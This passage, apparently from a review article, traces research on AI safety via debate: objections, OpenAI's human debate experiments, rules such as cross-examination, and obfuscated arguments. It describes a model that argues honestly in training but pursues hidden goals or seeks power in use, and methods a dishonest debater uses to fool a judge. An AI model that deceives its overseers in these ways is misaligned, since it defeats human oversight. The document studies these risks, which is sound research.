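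Worley was not persuaded that a judge could reliably punish lying, and thought training would probably produce systems that pursue victory instead of human values. Irving and colleagues shared some of this unease. They discussed one worry under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!", but replied that the obvious alternatives seem worse. For example, rewarding both debaters for seeming honest would let them collude, because there is no definition of honesty to check them against. They also pointed out that other training methods can teach a model to fool its reward function.

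Abram Demski examined this reply in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), which includes an argument by Kovařík for keeping the game zero-sum. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but add a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but will keep quiet if both debaters lose when the judge is confused.

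Demski nevertheless proposed a game that isn't zero-sum. The judge assesses each statement as it comes, and the debate may end at random after any statement. A debater gains one point for an objection the judge finds decisive, and loses two when its own statement draws one. It can concede at any time without losing more points.

The penalty has to be larger than the reward because a debater that has just lost a point might lie to win it back. If the debate has probability p of ending before the opponent can reply, the liar loses only 1 − p points on average from a one-point penalty, which is less than the point it gains. With a two-point penalty it loses 2(1 − p) points on average, which is more than one point as long as p is below one half.

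This game rewards honesty only if people can recognise bad arguments once someone explains what is wrong with them. Demski built on an idea from Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, that if an outcome is terrible by people's own values, there must be a way to explain to them why. Demski extended this to arguments, proposing that every false objection has a true objection to it. If that is right, an honest debater can always expose a lie, and two honest debaters have no reason to change strategy.

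But there may also be convincing false objections to true statements, in which case dishonest play could be stable too, and training might find it first. Demski estimated that under the two-to-one scoring, training would naturally move towards honesty only if lying were more than twice as hard as telling the truth. After a discussion with another researcher, Demski added a note conceding that the post gave little reason to prefer this scoring over a zero-sum game. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play under either system.

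### 5. A model may argue honestly in training and pursue other goals in use

Training can reward a model only for what it does during training. A model with goals of its own might argue honestly because honest arguments win, then behave differently once people rely on it. Researchers call this the problem of inner alignment, which means making a trained model's actual goals match the intended ones. It is especially relevant to debate because developers can stop running debates after training, leaving the model without an opponent to expose it.

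Irving and colleagues accepted that training could be unsafe even if the finished debaters would be honest. A dishonest system might behave well until its first successful attack on the judge or the software, and by then it could be out of control. They also described a dilemma. It is safer if debaters stay honest throughout training, and safer if debate can correct a debater that suddenly stops being honest, but developers who have only seen honest debaters don't know whether debate would correct a dishonest one.

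In the discussion of *The "AI Debate" Debate* (2020), a commenter distinguished between a debater that misleads the judge and one that tries to take over the world during the debate. These dangers may need different solutions, because a judge who rewards true statements discourages deception, but a debater can say only true things and still seek power.

The main reply at the time was to let debaters inspect each other's networks, so that one could win by showing the judge evidence of the other's hidden intentions. In 2020, nobody had tools that could do this reliably. Training models to use such tools might also require examples of deceptive models, which developers are trying not to create.

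Demski also saw a difficulty with penalising lies, which developers would want to do if they could detect lying inside a network. If Alice gives the best answer in a zero-sum debate, Bob may need a plausible lie to have any chance of winning, so the penalty could stop him from learning to play. This is less of a problem if Bob can give the same answer as Alice, as the 2018 rules allow. Irving and colleagues didn't claim to have solved inner alignment, and expected developers to use other safety methods alongside debate.

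### 6. Some knowledge may be impossible to explain, or debate may cost too much

A judge can sometimes settle a dispute without understanding the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that the first mistake is on page 1729. The debaters narrow this down to a claim about free functors, an idea from advanced algebra that the judge has never heard of. Both debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one forgetful functor, and that it has only one left adjoint. But Alice denies that there is only one free functor, and the judge can see that Alice has contradicted herself. Alice can't move her objection to another line of the proof, because she said that this was the first mistake.

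Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. A debater might slip in a step that looks logical but isn't. A debate might also run to 100 statements when the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory, such a judge can still settle very hard questions, just as an amateur can check the moves of a Go game one by one. But people might make more mistakes working this way.

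Knowledge that nobody can state formally is harder to deal with. Experts often rely on concepts they can't define exactly, and a very capable AI system might reason in ways no human knows. The system would first have to convince the judge that its reasoning was sound. A later post, *The limits of AI safety via debate*, compares this to persuading someone from 1800 that you played the video game Fortnite today, while an equally knowledgeable opponent denies it.

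Demski questioned whether even an ordinary judge could do what the theorem requires. The judge has to accept a claim about an enormous calculation until somebody refutes it, which amounts to assuming that at least one debater is honest. Demski argued that if judges instead assess each claim on its merits, debate may handle only questions in NP, where a person can check the answer once they see it.

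Short debates may also favour answers that are easy to defend. A reader discussing the proposal by Irving and colleagues gave the example of asking for a computer program. If a good design takes too long to explain, the debaters will write programs that are small or fast, because those advantages are easy to demonstrate. Irving replied that one could equally call this a preference for answers people can be confident about. He thought the important question was whether debaters would respond with misleading answers or with less precise ones, including "I don't know".

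Finally, a method that makes AI systems weaker or more expensive may lose out to less careful methods. With debate, a model might need extra capacity to argue for its answers as well as produce them, and people give feedback much more slowly than a simulator does. Irving and colleagues replied that other training methods also need extra networks that developers later discard, and that models trained to predict judges' verdicts could reduce the human work. They also thought people might not want to use answers that no AI system could explain, and that it could be worth waiting for systems able to explain them.

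In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, Ngo (2021) drew some support for debate from the theory that explicit reasoning evolved in humans mainly to win arguments. If so, training AI systems to argue might make them better at reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, replied that the theory "seems obviously false".

### Results that could have answered the objections

Some of the six objections called for experiments and others for better theory.

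| Objection | Kind | Result that would have answered it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biased or manipulated judges | Empirical | People who begin with a false belief reach the right answer after debates against skilled liars, and longer debates reduce their bias |
| 2. Rules that don't favour truth | Theoretical, but experiments must show which real questions fit the theory | A proof that truth wins for a broad class of realistic questions, including those with many weak pieces of evidence |
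| 3. Flaws too costly to find | Theoretical first, then empirical | Rules under which an honest debater can win without much more computation than a liar, and trials in which real debaters do so |
| 4. Training that misses honest play | Mostly empirical | Debaters trained by self-play give more accurate answers as they get better at winning, and remain honest as training continues |
| 5. Other goals in use | Empirical, but good behaviour in debates can't settle it | A reliable way to detect or prevent hidden goals, tested on models known to have them |
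| 6. Knowledge that can't be explained, and cost | Empirical | Laypeople correctly judge disputes between experts that depend on informal knowledge, and models trained by debate perform as well as others at a similar cost |

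## Debates between people at OpenAI, and the rules they led to

Several of these results depended on debates in ordinary language, which no AI system could hold well in 2019. That year, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people play the debaters until AI systems could.

### People in every role

Irving and Askell argued that researchers could study human judges without machine learning. Two people who know a subject would debate it in front of someone who doesn't, with one of them arguing for a wrong answer. They thought some of what researchers learned about judges should remain useful as training methods changed, because people would stay the same.

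The 2018 paper had left open whether people judge well enough for debate to work. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would make a judge below the necessary level even less accurate, because the debaters could exploit the judge's biases. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", just as Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and had improved forecasters in general with a little training.

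Good test questions are hard to find. The experimenters have to know the right answer, but the judge must not, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The full argument must also be too long for the debate, or the honest debater could write it out. And the judge needs something to check. A debate about a coin flip, for example, is useless if only the debaters saw the coin land.

Irving and Askell worried most about experiments that would make debate look better than it is. As in the cat-or-dog game, honest players might win only because people are bad at lying, which they may dislike or have little practice in. A failed experiment with human debaters would therefore be easier to believe than a successful one.

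People at OpenAI had already tried a few such debates. In one, two experts argued about whether P and BPP, two classes of computational problem, are probably equal. The layperson listening misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

In a later debate about quantum computers, which Irving described in his podcast interview, the judge could ask questions throughout and each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The liar invented an algorithm that took a small amount from one amplitude and added it to another. Amplitudes are numbers whose squares give the probabilities of different outcomes. The honest debater quoted a sentence saying that the probabilities must always add up to one, then showed that the squared amplitudes no longer did. Every judge chose the honest debater, including several who saw only the transcript.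 This suggests that judges should be able to ask questions, but two debates on different topics can't establish it.

Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists to work on it.

### Physics puzzles

A small team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 studying debates between people. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) compare their problem to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy or wrong ones. The team wanted rules under which the expert would do best by giving correct answers.

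The OpenAI researchers took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. People who understand the physics can be sure of this, but most others find it confusing.

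The team avoided questions that needed much formal mathematics, where they were already fairly confident debate would work. They also had trouble with a question about slinkies. Videos showed the right answer, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could explain it convincingly. Their debates therefore tested knowledge that experts can explain, and didn't address the objection that some knowledge can't be put into an argument.

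At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The team would compare how accurate the workers were before seeing any arguments, after reading a debate, and after reading one explanation of either the right answer or a wrong one. The single-explanation setup resembles what later researchers called consultancy.

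The team gave up this plan partly because the workers rushed, but the debates were also unreliable with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team therefore stopped collecting statistics and worked on the rules. They would run some debates, work out how the dishonest debater was winning, write a rule against it and try again. They wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

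Barnes and Christiano described the later work in *Debate update* in December 2020. They had tried recruiting judges through Positly, another website for finding research participants, but many were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then began screening judges, who had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them. Someone who knew about as much physics as a judge, and who had not seen the debate, settled disputes over what a puzzle's wording meant.

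Neither write-up reports how many debates the team ran or how often the judges were right. In at least one debate, Barnes played both sides. She told Filan on his podcast in 2021 that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work. A small group was trying to design a better game, and it changed the rules, debaters and judges as it went.

This makes the failures more informative than the successes. If a liar fools a clever judge, that shows the rules allow it, even without statistics. But when the team says that a new rule seemed to help, the improvement could have come from better judges, more practiced honest debaters, or liars who hadn't yet found a way around the rule. Controlled comparisons came later, including one with human and AI judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

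### Making the liar answer

The dishonest debater's simplest tactic was to avoid the question. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice had an uneven density. The liar pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Judges lost track of which points the debaters had answered, and both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive arguments. The liar could also speak first, frame the problem misleadingly, and support that framing with statements that were each true.

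The team replaced free conversation with recursive debate, which splits a claim into subclaims and continues on one disputed subclaim at a time. Both debaters submit their arguments simultaneously, so neither can control the terms of the debate alone. Under the rules in the first write-up, an argument has two to four claims and at most 250 characters in total. Each debater then objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other concedes or challenges each objection. The next round covers only one of the challenged objections. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate, so a good argument in an earlier round can't make up for a false claim in the last one.

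The judges were also told to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so they could accept anything both debaters agreed on and rule against a debater they caught lying. This assumption will often be false in training. Barnes and colleagues argued that this doesn't matter for perfect players, as long as an honest debater would beat any dishonest one. But early in training both debaters may be dishonest, and judges following this instruction might not reliably reward the one that lies less. Training would then do little to improve the model gradually.

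### True statements that mislead

Recursive debate gave a dishonest debater a new way to mislead the judge, which was to make claims that are all true but together suggest something false. For example, the debater could say that floating ice takes up more room than the water it melts into, and let the judge conclude that the water level must fall as the ice melts. The claim is true, but the conclusion is false because part of the ice was above the surface. If the honest debater can attack only individual claims, they can't rebut this argument.

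Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can choose this question as the subject of the next round and explain why the conclusion doesn't follow.

They also switched from asking judges whether a claim was true to asking which of two answers to a question was better. A claim like "The king of France is bald" is hard to call true or false when France has no king. Under the new rule, a cautious answer could also beat a confident one that went beyond the evidence. The drawback, Barnes told Filan, is that a debater can argue that an answer is better because of what will happen if the judge chooses it, and the debate may turn into one about ethics.

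### Cross-examination

Short statements are often ambiguous. In a debate about an iceberg floating in a tub, with an air bubble inside the ice, the liar claimed that when the air escaped, the iceberg would displace more water and make the tub overflow. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the total amount of displaced water doesn't increase. The liar used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. Honest debaters only sometimes managed to explain the trick in the space they had.

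The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater asks a saved copy of its opponent what an earlier statement meant. The copy was saved just after the opponent made the statement, so its answer can't depend on anything that happened later in the debate.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether the train or the bus gets someone to work sooner. The bus takes 30 minutes from door to door. Alice falsely argues that the train is quicker, claiming that the train journey takes 20 minutes and that a 20-minute journey is quicker than the bus. She hasn't said whether "journey" includes the 15-minute walk to the station. She will exclude the walk if Bob attacks her first claim and include it if he attacks the second.

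Bob asks the saved copy of Alice, "Does the journey include the walk?" The copy can't tell which claim he will attack. If it answers "no", Bob attacks the second claim, because 20 minutes on the train and 15 on foot make 35. If it answers "yes", he attacks the first claim, because the whole trip takes 35 minutes. Bob can also ask several copies the same question and show the judge any contradiction between their answers.

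Barnes first thought of making debaters list in advance every claim they might need. Nobody could write such a list, because an opponent can ask about anything. A colleague, Chelsea Voss, suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacked the later information. This gives much the same protection as a complete list, but the debater only has to answer questions that come up.

Cross-examination suits AI models because developers can save a model at any point and run many copies of it. If both debaters are copies of one model and can read each other's activations, one can also predict what a copy of the other will say. People can't do this, so the team devised substitutes. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer could return to the original statement and replay the debate from there. This works only if both debaters act in good faith, since a losing debater could keep going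 back.

Another version used teams of two. One teammate left the room, came back, read the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answered the question about it. In an early form, the other team won if it could tell which of two answers came from the teammate who had left. A reader pointed out that a guess would be right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should demand this test.

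Training models this way may also be a problem, because a debater needs its own copies to answer consistently without its opponent, another copy of the same model, being able to predict those answers. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates can't secretly agree on a move but lose unless they all make the same one. They suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, in which case self-play might never converge.

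### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also increases what debate can do in theory. An ordinary debate can settle only questions in PSPACE, because a computer could work out the winner by trying every possible debate in turn, with only enough memory for one transcript at a time. With cross-examination, debate can settle every question in NEXP, the class of questions where a "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

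The gain comes from calculations so large that a debater can't write down even one stage for the judge. Suppose Alice says that a calculation starts at A, reaches B halfway through and ends at C, when it actually ends somewhere else. She can only describe B briefly, and many exact versions fit her description. If Bob attacks the first half, she chooses a version of B that follows from A, and if he attacks the second half, she chooses one that leads to C.

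Now suppose Bob can question a copy of Alice saved at the start, asking it for any single digit of any stage of the calculation. If the copy usually gives the same answer to each question, its answers amount to one fixed version of the whole calculation, though nobody writes it out. That version ends in a false result, so at least one step must be wrong. Bob keeps halving the calculation until only a wrong step is left, which has few enough digits for the judge to read. If Alice changes one of those digits, Bob asks the copy for it again and shows the judge that her answer differs from the copy's.

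To do this, Bob must be able to find the wrong step in an exponentially long calculation. Like the 2018 theorem, the result assumes that debaters have unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used "cross-examination" for their own method, which checks one disputed step and needs no saved copies.

### Paying to choose the subject

Someone has to decide which disagreement the next round will be about. A judge who doesn't know the subject can only guess which one to choose. If a randomly chosen debater decides, the liar can return to the same pointless question whenever chosen, and the debate may never reach a claim simple enough to judge, which would make the method as useless as if the liar had won.

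Barnes and Christiano had debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which part of an argument to examine next. If neither debater wants to do this, the debate ends. If one does, that debater chooses, and if both do, one of them is picked at random to choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, expose the mistake, and win back more than they gave up. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument has no mistake to find, so they give up points for nothing. The judge's verdict therefore benefits from what the debaters know about each other's arguments.

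### Overconfidence

Debaters also need to be able to say that something is probably true. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the liar wins 98% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. For example, the liar's score can be calculated by dividing the probability the liar gave to the correct outcome by the probability the honest debater gave to it, then taking the natural logarithm. If the liar gives the claim a 99.99% chance of being true and the honest debater gives it 98%, the liar gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02 points, when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 points when it is false. If the honest debater's 98% is accurate,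 the liar loses about 0.09 points on average. This works only if training rewards the average score instead of the number of wins.

Separate probabilities can still misrepresent what a debater knows. An honest debater may be sure that one of two claims is false without knowing which. Giving each claim a 50% chance of being true would suggest that both could be true. A further rule lets the debater say that the first claim has a 50% chance and that the second has a 0% chance if the first is true.

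### Looking for better liars

In August 2020, Barnes publicly invited people to test the rules by trying to win dishonestly. She wanted opponents who knew physics, were good at deception and believed that a dishonest strategy should win. They would face trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI offered $30 an hour. Judges would have five minutes to assess the final round. She planned a pilot with a few people and, if the rules held up, would then add participants or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

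This would have been a harder test than debates within the team. But by December, Barnes and Christiano had found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, with an error that neither debater could find, and that none of their rules could prevent this.

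## Obfuscated arguments, whose error neither debater can find

The rules that Barnes and Christiano had tried all help an honest debater who knows which part of the opponent's argument is wrong. Giving up points to choose the next subject, for example, pays off only for a debater who can then expose a mistake. In December 2020, they described a kind of argument that takes this knowledge away. An obfuscated argument meets four conditions:

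- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of false steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search will probably miss those steps.
- Neither debater knows where the false steps are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Now suppose the honest debater, Bob, defends a true conclusion with an equally large argument. A few errors anywhere would ruin the argument, and nobody can check all of it. Alice, the dishonest debater, says that it contains an error but that she can't tell where. The judge sees much the same thing in both cases, with one debater saying the risk of an error in a complicated argument is low enough to trust it and the other saying the risk is too high. Any step the judge checks will always be correct in Bob's argument and almost always correct in Alice's.

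Bob could solve this problem by convincing the judge that Alice would have found any flaw in his argument. Her failure to name one would then count in his favour. But it may not be true that she would have found one, or Bob may not know whether it is. Even if he does know, he may know it only from having worked on many similar problems, and he can't turn that experience into an argument the judge can check.

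### One false claim in 1,024

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a debater can build such an argument. In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, has an even chance of being true. She then makes two claims:

- (1) A is true.
- (2) A implies F.

Together, these prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false, but Bob can't say which unless he knows whether A is true.

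Alice defends each claim with two more. For claim 1, she picks another uncertain statement, B:

- (1.1) B implies A.
- (1.2) If B implies A, then A is true.

For claim 2, she does the same with a statement C:

- (2.1) C implies claim 2.
- (2.2) If C implies claim 2, then claim 2 is true.

Only one of the four new claims is false, and which one it is depends on A, B and C.

| A | B | C | The only false claim |
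|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
| True | Either | False | 2.2 |
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |

Alice can keep splitting claims this way for as long as she likes. Splitting a true claim gives two true parts, and splitting a false one gives exactly one false part, so after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks 20 at random has a 20 in 1,024 chance of finding it, or about 2%. After twenty rounds there are more than a million claims, and 20 random checks would find the false one about twice in 100,000 attempts.

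Recursive debate doesn't help, because it follows only one subclaim at each split. If each split has two subclaims and Bob has to guess which one to attack, he reaches a false claim ten splits down in one of 1,024 debates on average. In the 2018 prime-counting example, Bob knew the true counts, so he didn't have to guess.

Barnes and colleagues had already analyzed a counting debate in which the debaters lack those counts. Suppose both debaters know the true total for a long range and can count exactly within short blocks, but have to estimate anything in between. Alice claims a total that is eight too high. Each time she has to divide a range, she spreads the excess evenly between her estimates for the two halves. Neither half looks wrong to Bob, so he picks one at random, which on average leaves out half of the excess. If the range contains 1,024 blocks, roughly eight of them have a wrong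 count, and Bob's ten guesses lead him to one of those less than 1% of the time.

### A number that nobody could factor

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody had been able to find.

Bob says the number has prime factors. He runs a test that can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and he gives a proof that the test is reliable. Alice says the number has no prime factors. She picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it, choosing X so that the two claims seem equally likely.

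At least one of Alice's claims is false, but if Bob could reliably challenge a false one every time she divided the range, he could factor RSA-2048. He can only say that since his own argument is good, one of her claims must be wrong. Alice can reply that one of the steps in his proof must be wrong, though she doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to work. Bob could explain to the judge that finding a mistake in his proof would be far easier than factoring the number. If Alice can't find a mistake, there probably isn't one, whereas Bob's failure to find a factor is almost no evidence about whether one exists. Judges could also learn to reject arguments like Alice's on sight. One reader asked why the judge couldn't just check all of Bob's proof, and Barnes accepted in her interview with Filan that the proof would be fairly short. However, mathematicians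 have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so failing to find a mistake isn't always good evidence that there is none.

### Water from two pipes

The OpenAI team ran into an early form of the problem in a physics debate in which Barnes played both sides. The question was whether one of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes was confident that, without friction, both had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could use the difference to build a perpetual motion machine.

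As the dishonest debater, she could still argue for a difference from Bernoulli's principle. Under this principle, a fluid that loses no energy has lower pressure where it flows faster at the same height. The pressure therefore seemed to be higher in one of the pipes, and higher pressure should make water squirt farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

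A judge might have sided with her anyway, since the argument about perpetual motion is simpler. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to depend on this, because the judge would have to compare the overall strength of two large arguments about physics, while debate is supposed to reduce the dispute to one small claim. They thought judging small claims was more likely to keep working on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

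By December, Barnes and Christiano had a general method for building such arguments in ordinary language. To defend her answer, Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends the subclaim the same way. After many repetitions, she has either reached a true claim or collected many false ones that she is allowed to assume. With enough false assumptions, she can easily defend a false answer.

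Choosing subclaims takes more skill in an ordinary debate than in formal logic, where A could be any uncertain statement, even that a stranger was born in an even-numbered month. A judge would notice that this had nothing to do with icebergs, so each subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say. It also has to be substantial enough that falsely assuming it would help Alice's case.

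Barnes and Christiano wrote arguments of this kind for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, the method worked for every physics question they used. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without checking every step, because the early splits didn't show which half contained the mistake.

### From PSPACE to MA

The results for PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have it, but they hoped that AI models would develop clever ways of representing problems that seem impossibly large to people. A debater could then explain a few parts of an enormous argument to the judge without writing out the rest.

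They came to think this hope was too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computation, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debater can verify within that limit. In complexity terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can settle only problems in a class called MA, rather than all of PSPACE.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, a helper with unlimited computing power, gives Arthur a single written proof. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and can make random choices. A question is in MA if some proof will very probably convince Arthur when the answer is "yes", and every proof will very probably fail when the answer is "no". MA is like NP, except that the checker can use randomness and has a small chance of making a mistake.

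MA contains NP and lies inside PSPACE, and many computer scientists suspect that it equals NP. Irving and colleagues had compared NP to the tasks a person can judge without a debate. By that comparison, the problem removes nearly all of the benefit that the theorem showed from adding a second debater.

In the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post, a reader suggested that each debater write out a full argument in language the judge can understand. The opponent could then quote any sentence that lacked support, and the writer would have to quote the sentences that supported it. The reply was that this works and that real debates would probably look much like it. However, the method works only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

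Barnes and Christiano add that developers who can check enough steps to tell the two kinds of argument apart don't need a complicated debate. Both debaters could write out their entire arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws. This would still be useful, because the model could check arguments much too long for a person to read.

### What was new, and how well the team had shown it

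Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier, in general terms, that the best way to play a debate might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano claimed only one new finding, that when people debate in ordinary language, a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose. Such a debater might therefore be able to do this on many kinds of question, including ones that don't look computationally hard.

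The evidence for this was informal. Barnes told Filan in April 2021 that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a person could get good at producing them with practice. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was that nobody had tested this systematically. Obfuscated arguments were also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater already had plenty of other ways to confuse the judge.

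The physics examples are therefore good evidence that people can write a wrong argument whose flaw is hard to find, even for someone who knows the right answer, but weak evidence about how often an independent expert would miss it. One reply to the post also pointed out that a trained model might be better than people at writing such arguments. Later researchers have taken the problem seriously despite the lack of a controlled test. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) includes a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments among its requirements.

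### Can the honest debater say that the argument looks suspicious?

If Bob can't find the flaw, he might still be able to warn the judge that Alice's argument is obfuscated. A reader suggested that Bob start a debate about whether it is, and was told in reply that this was the obvious next step. Bob would need to point to a feature of Alice's argument that honest arguments lack.

Barnes and Christiano considered whether an obfuscated argument would stand out because nobody came to believe its conclusion through that argument. But honest debaters also often present arguments that differ from how they reached their conclusions. An expert may reach an answer through a shortcut or intuition that the judge doesn't share, and then have to build a longer argument without it.

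Length isn't a reliable sign of an obfuscated argument either. To compare honest arguments with obfuscated ones, Barnes and Christiano started to write out honest arguments for two of their physics puzzles. The first had around 30 claims when it was less than half written. On claims simple enough to judge, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

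Such small differences matter because every step has to be right. If each of 30 steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the argument has about a 74% chance of being right. With a 4% chance of error per step, that falls to about 29%. A judge who can't tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk therefore can't tell a fairly good argument from a poor one.

The second honest argument, about three icebergs, had more than 20 claims, and only one branch had reached a simple claim. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of the intermediate claims. To fix this, the debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg.

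An expert may still sense that something is wrong. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might be suspicious of an opponent who reasoned about forces when an argument about energy would normally be simpler. In a debate about quantum physics, she would have no idea what a normal argument looked like. Most judges would have the same problem, since debate is meant for subjects they don't know. Bob could tell them that he has solved many such problems and that Alice's approach usually makes them messier, but they couldn't check this. An obfuscated argument can therefore succeed even if it looks odd to every expert, as long as none of them can explain why to the judge.

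### Beyond physics, and beyond debate

The same reader wondered whether the problem was peculiar to physics. Nobody had tested this systematically on other subjects, but Barnes and Christiano's explanation would apply to many of them. They argue that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they can prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. The expert uses concepts that make the reasoning short. Without them, the argument becomes much longer, and the expert's knowledge may not help to find a mistake in it.

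*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same gap for AI systems. A computation may be short in a form the AI can judge but far too long for the AI to write out in a form people can judge. The natural solution is to break the problem into parts simple enough for people to judge, using the short form as a guide, but obfuscated arguments can arise in the process. This difficulty should therefore be least serious on questions where experts already reason in steps a layperson could follow.

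Some of what a model has learned may have no step-by-step argument behind it. For example, it may have learned that arguments about energy usually give the right answer because they did so on most of its training data. To defend this in a debate, it would have to report how well such arguments worked on each half of the data, then split whichever half its opponent challenged and do the same again. Barnes told Filan that no efficient model would store these results.

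Barnes and Christiano hoped that another method, imitative generalisation, could deal with such knowledge. The model would write down what it had learned as instructions, and people would judge whether the instructions were plausible and gave the right answers on labelled examples. In Barnes's example, a model learns to recognise dog breeds from photographs in which all the huskies are standing in snow. People would reject the rule that any snowy picture shows a husky, even if it worked on every training photograph. Barnes said they had no practical version of the method yet.

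Amplification, a related proposal in which a person splits a question into subquestions for a model to answer, has a similar weakness. According to a reply to the post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. A split that leads to a wrong answer can look just like one that leads to a right answer unless someone works through all the subquestions. The problem can therefore arise without an opponent, in any method that accepts a large argument after checking a small part of it.

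### Which arguments a judge can still trust

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw in it when its conclusion is wrong. This could be true of an argument small enough for the search to find even a single flaw, or of a large argument that is robust, meaning that its conclusion is correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and its conclusion can be false only if at least a tenth of them are. If the conclusion is false, 20 random checks will find a false step about 88% of the time, compared with 2% if only one step were false.

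Debate might therefore still let people rely on arguments they couldn't understand unaided, but only if the arguments are small relative to the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this small or this robust. They wrote that researchers who want to supervise AI systems making such decisions would have to find either a restricted class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find, or a way to trust what models learn from data without debating each case.

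## Why work on debate slowed in 2021 and 2022

Researchers published little on debate in the two years after Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments. By April 2021, Barnes had stopped running debates between people at OpenAI. Most of what appeared afterwards was commentary, including interviews with her and Irving. The main new experiments were two 2022 studies led from New York University, and both found that reading arguments didn't help people answer hard questions about a text.

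Some work continued unpublished. Daniel Filan opened a 2022 episode of his podcast AXRP, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, by asking what had happened to debate. Irving replied that he was "still doing that stuff" at DeepMind. His team had built parts of a debate system but hadn't shared them.

### Why the OpenAI team stopped

Barnes and colleagues list four main researchers on the OpenAI team in late 2019: Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang. Irving moved to DeepMind, and by April 2021 Christiano was starting his own research organisation. Ouyang was first author on the 2022 InstructGPT paper, which used ordinary human feedback. Amodei, who had helped propose debate, left to head Anthropic, another AI company.

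These moves broke up a small team, so they may well have slowed the work. But this is an inference, since neither Barnes nor Irving gave the moves as a reason. Barnes also stopped working on debate while she was still at OpenAI, and Irving continued after he left.

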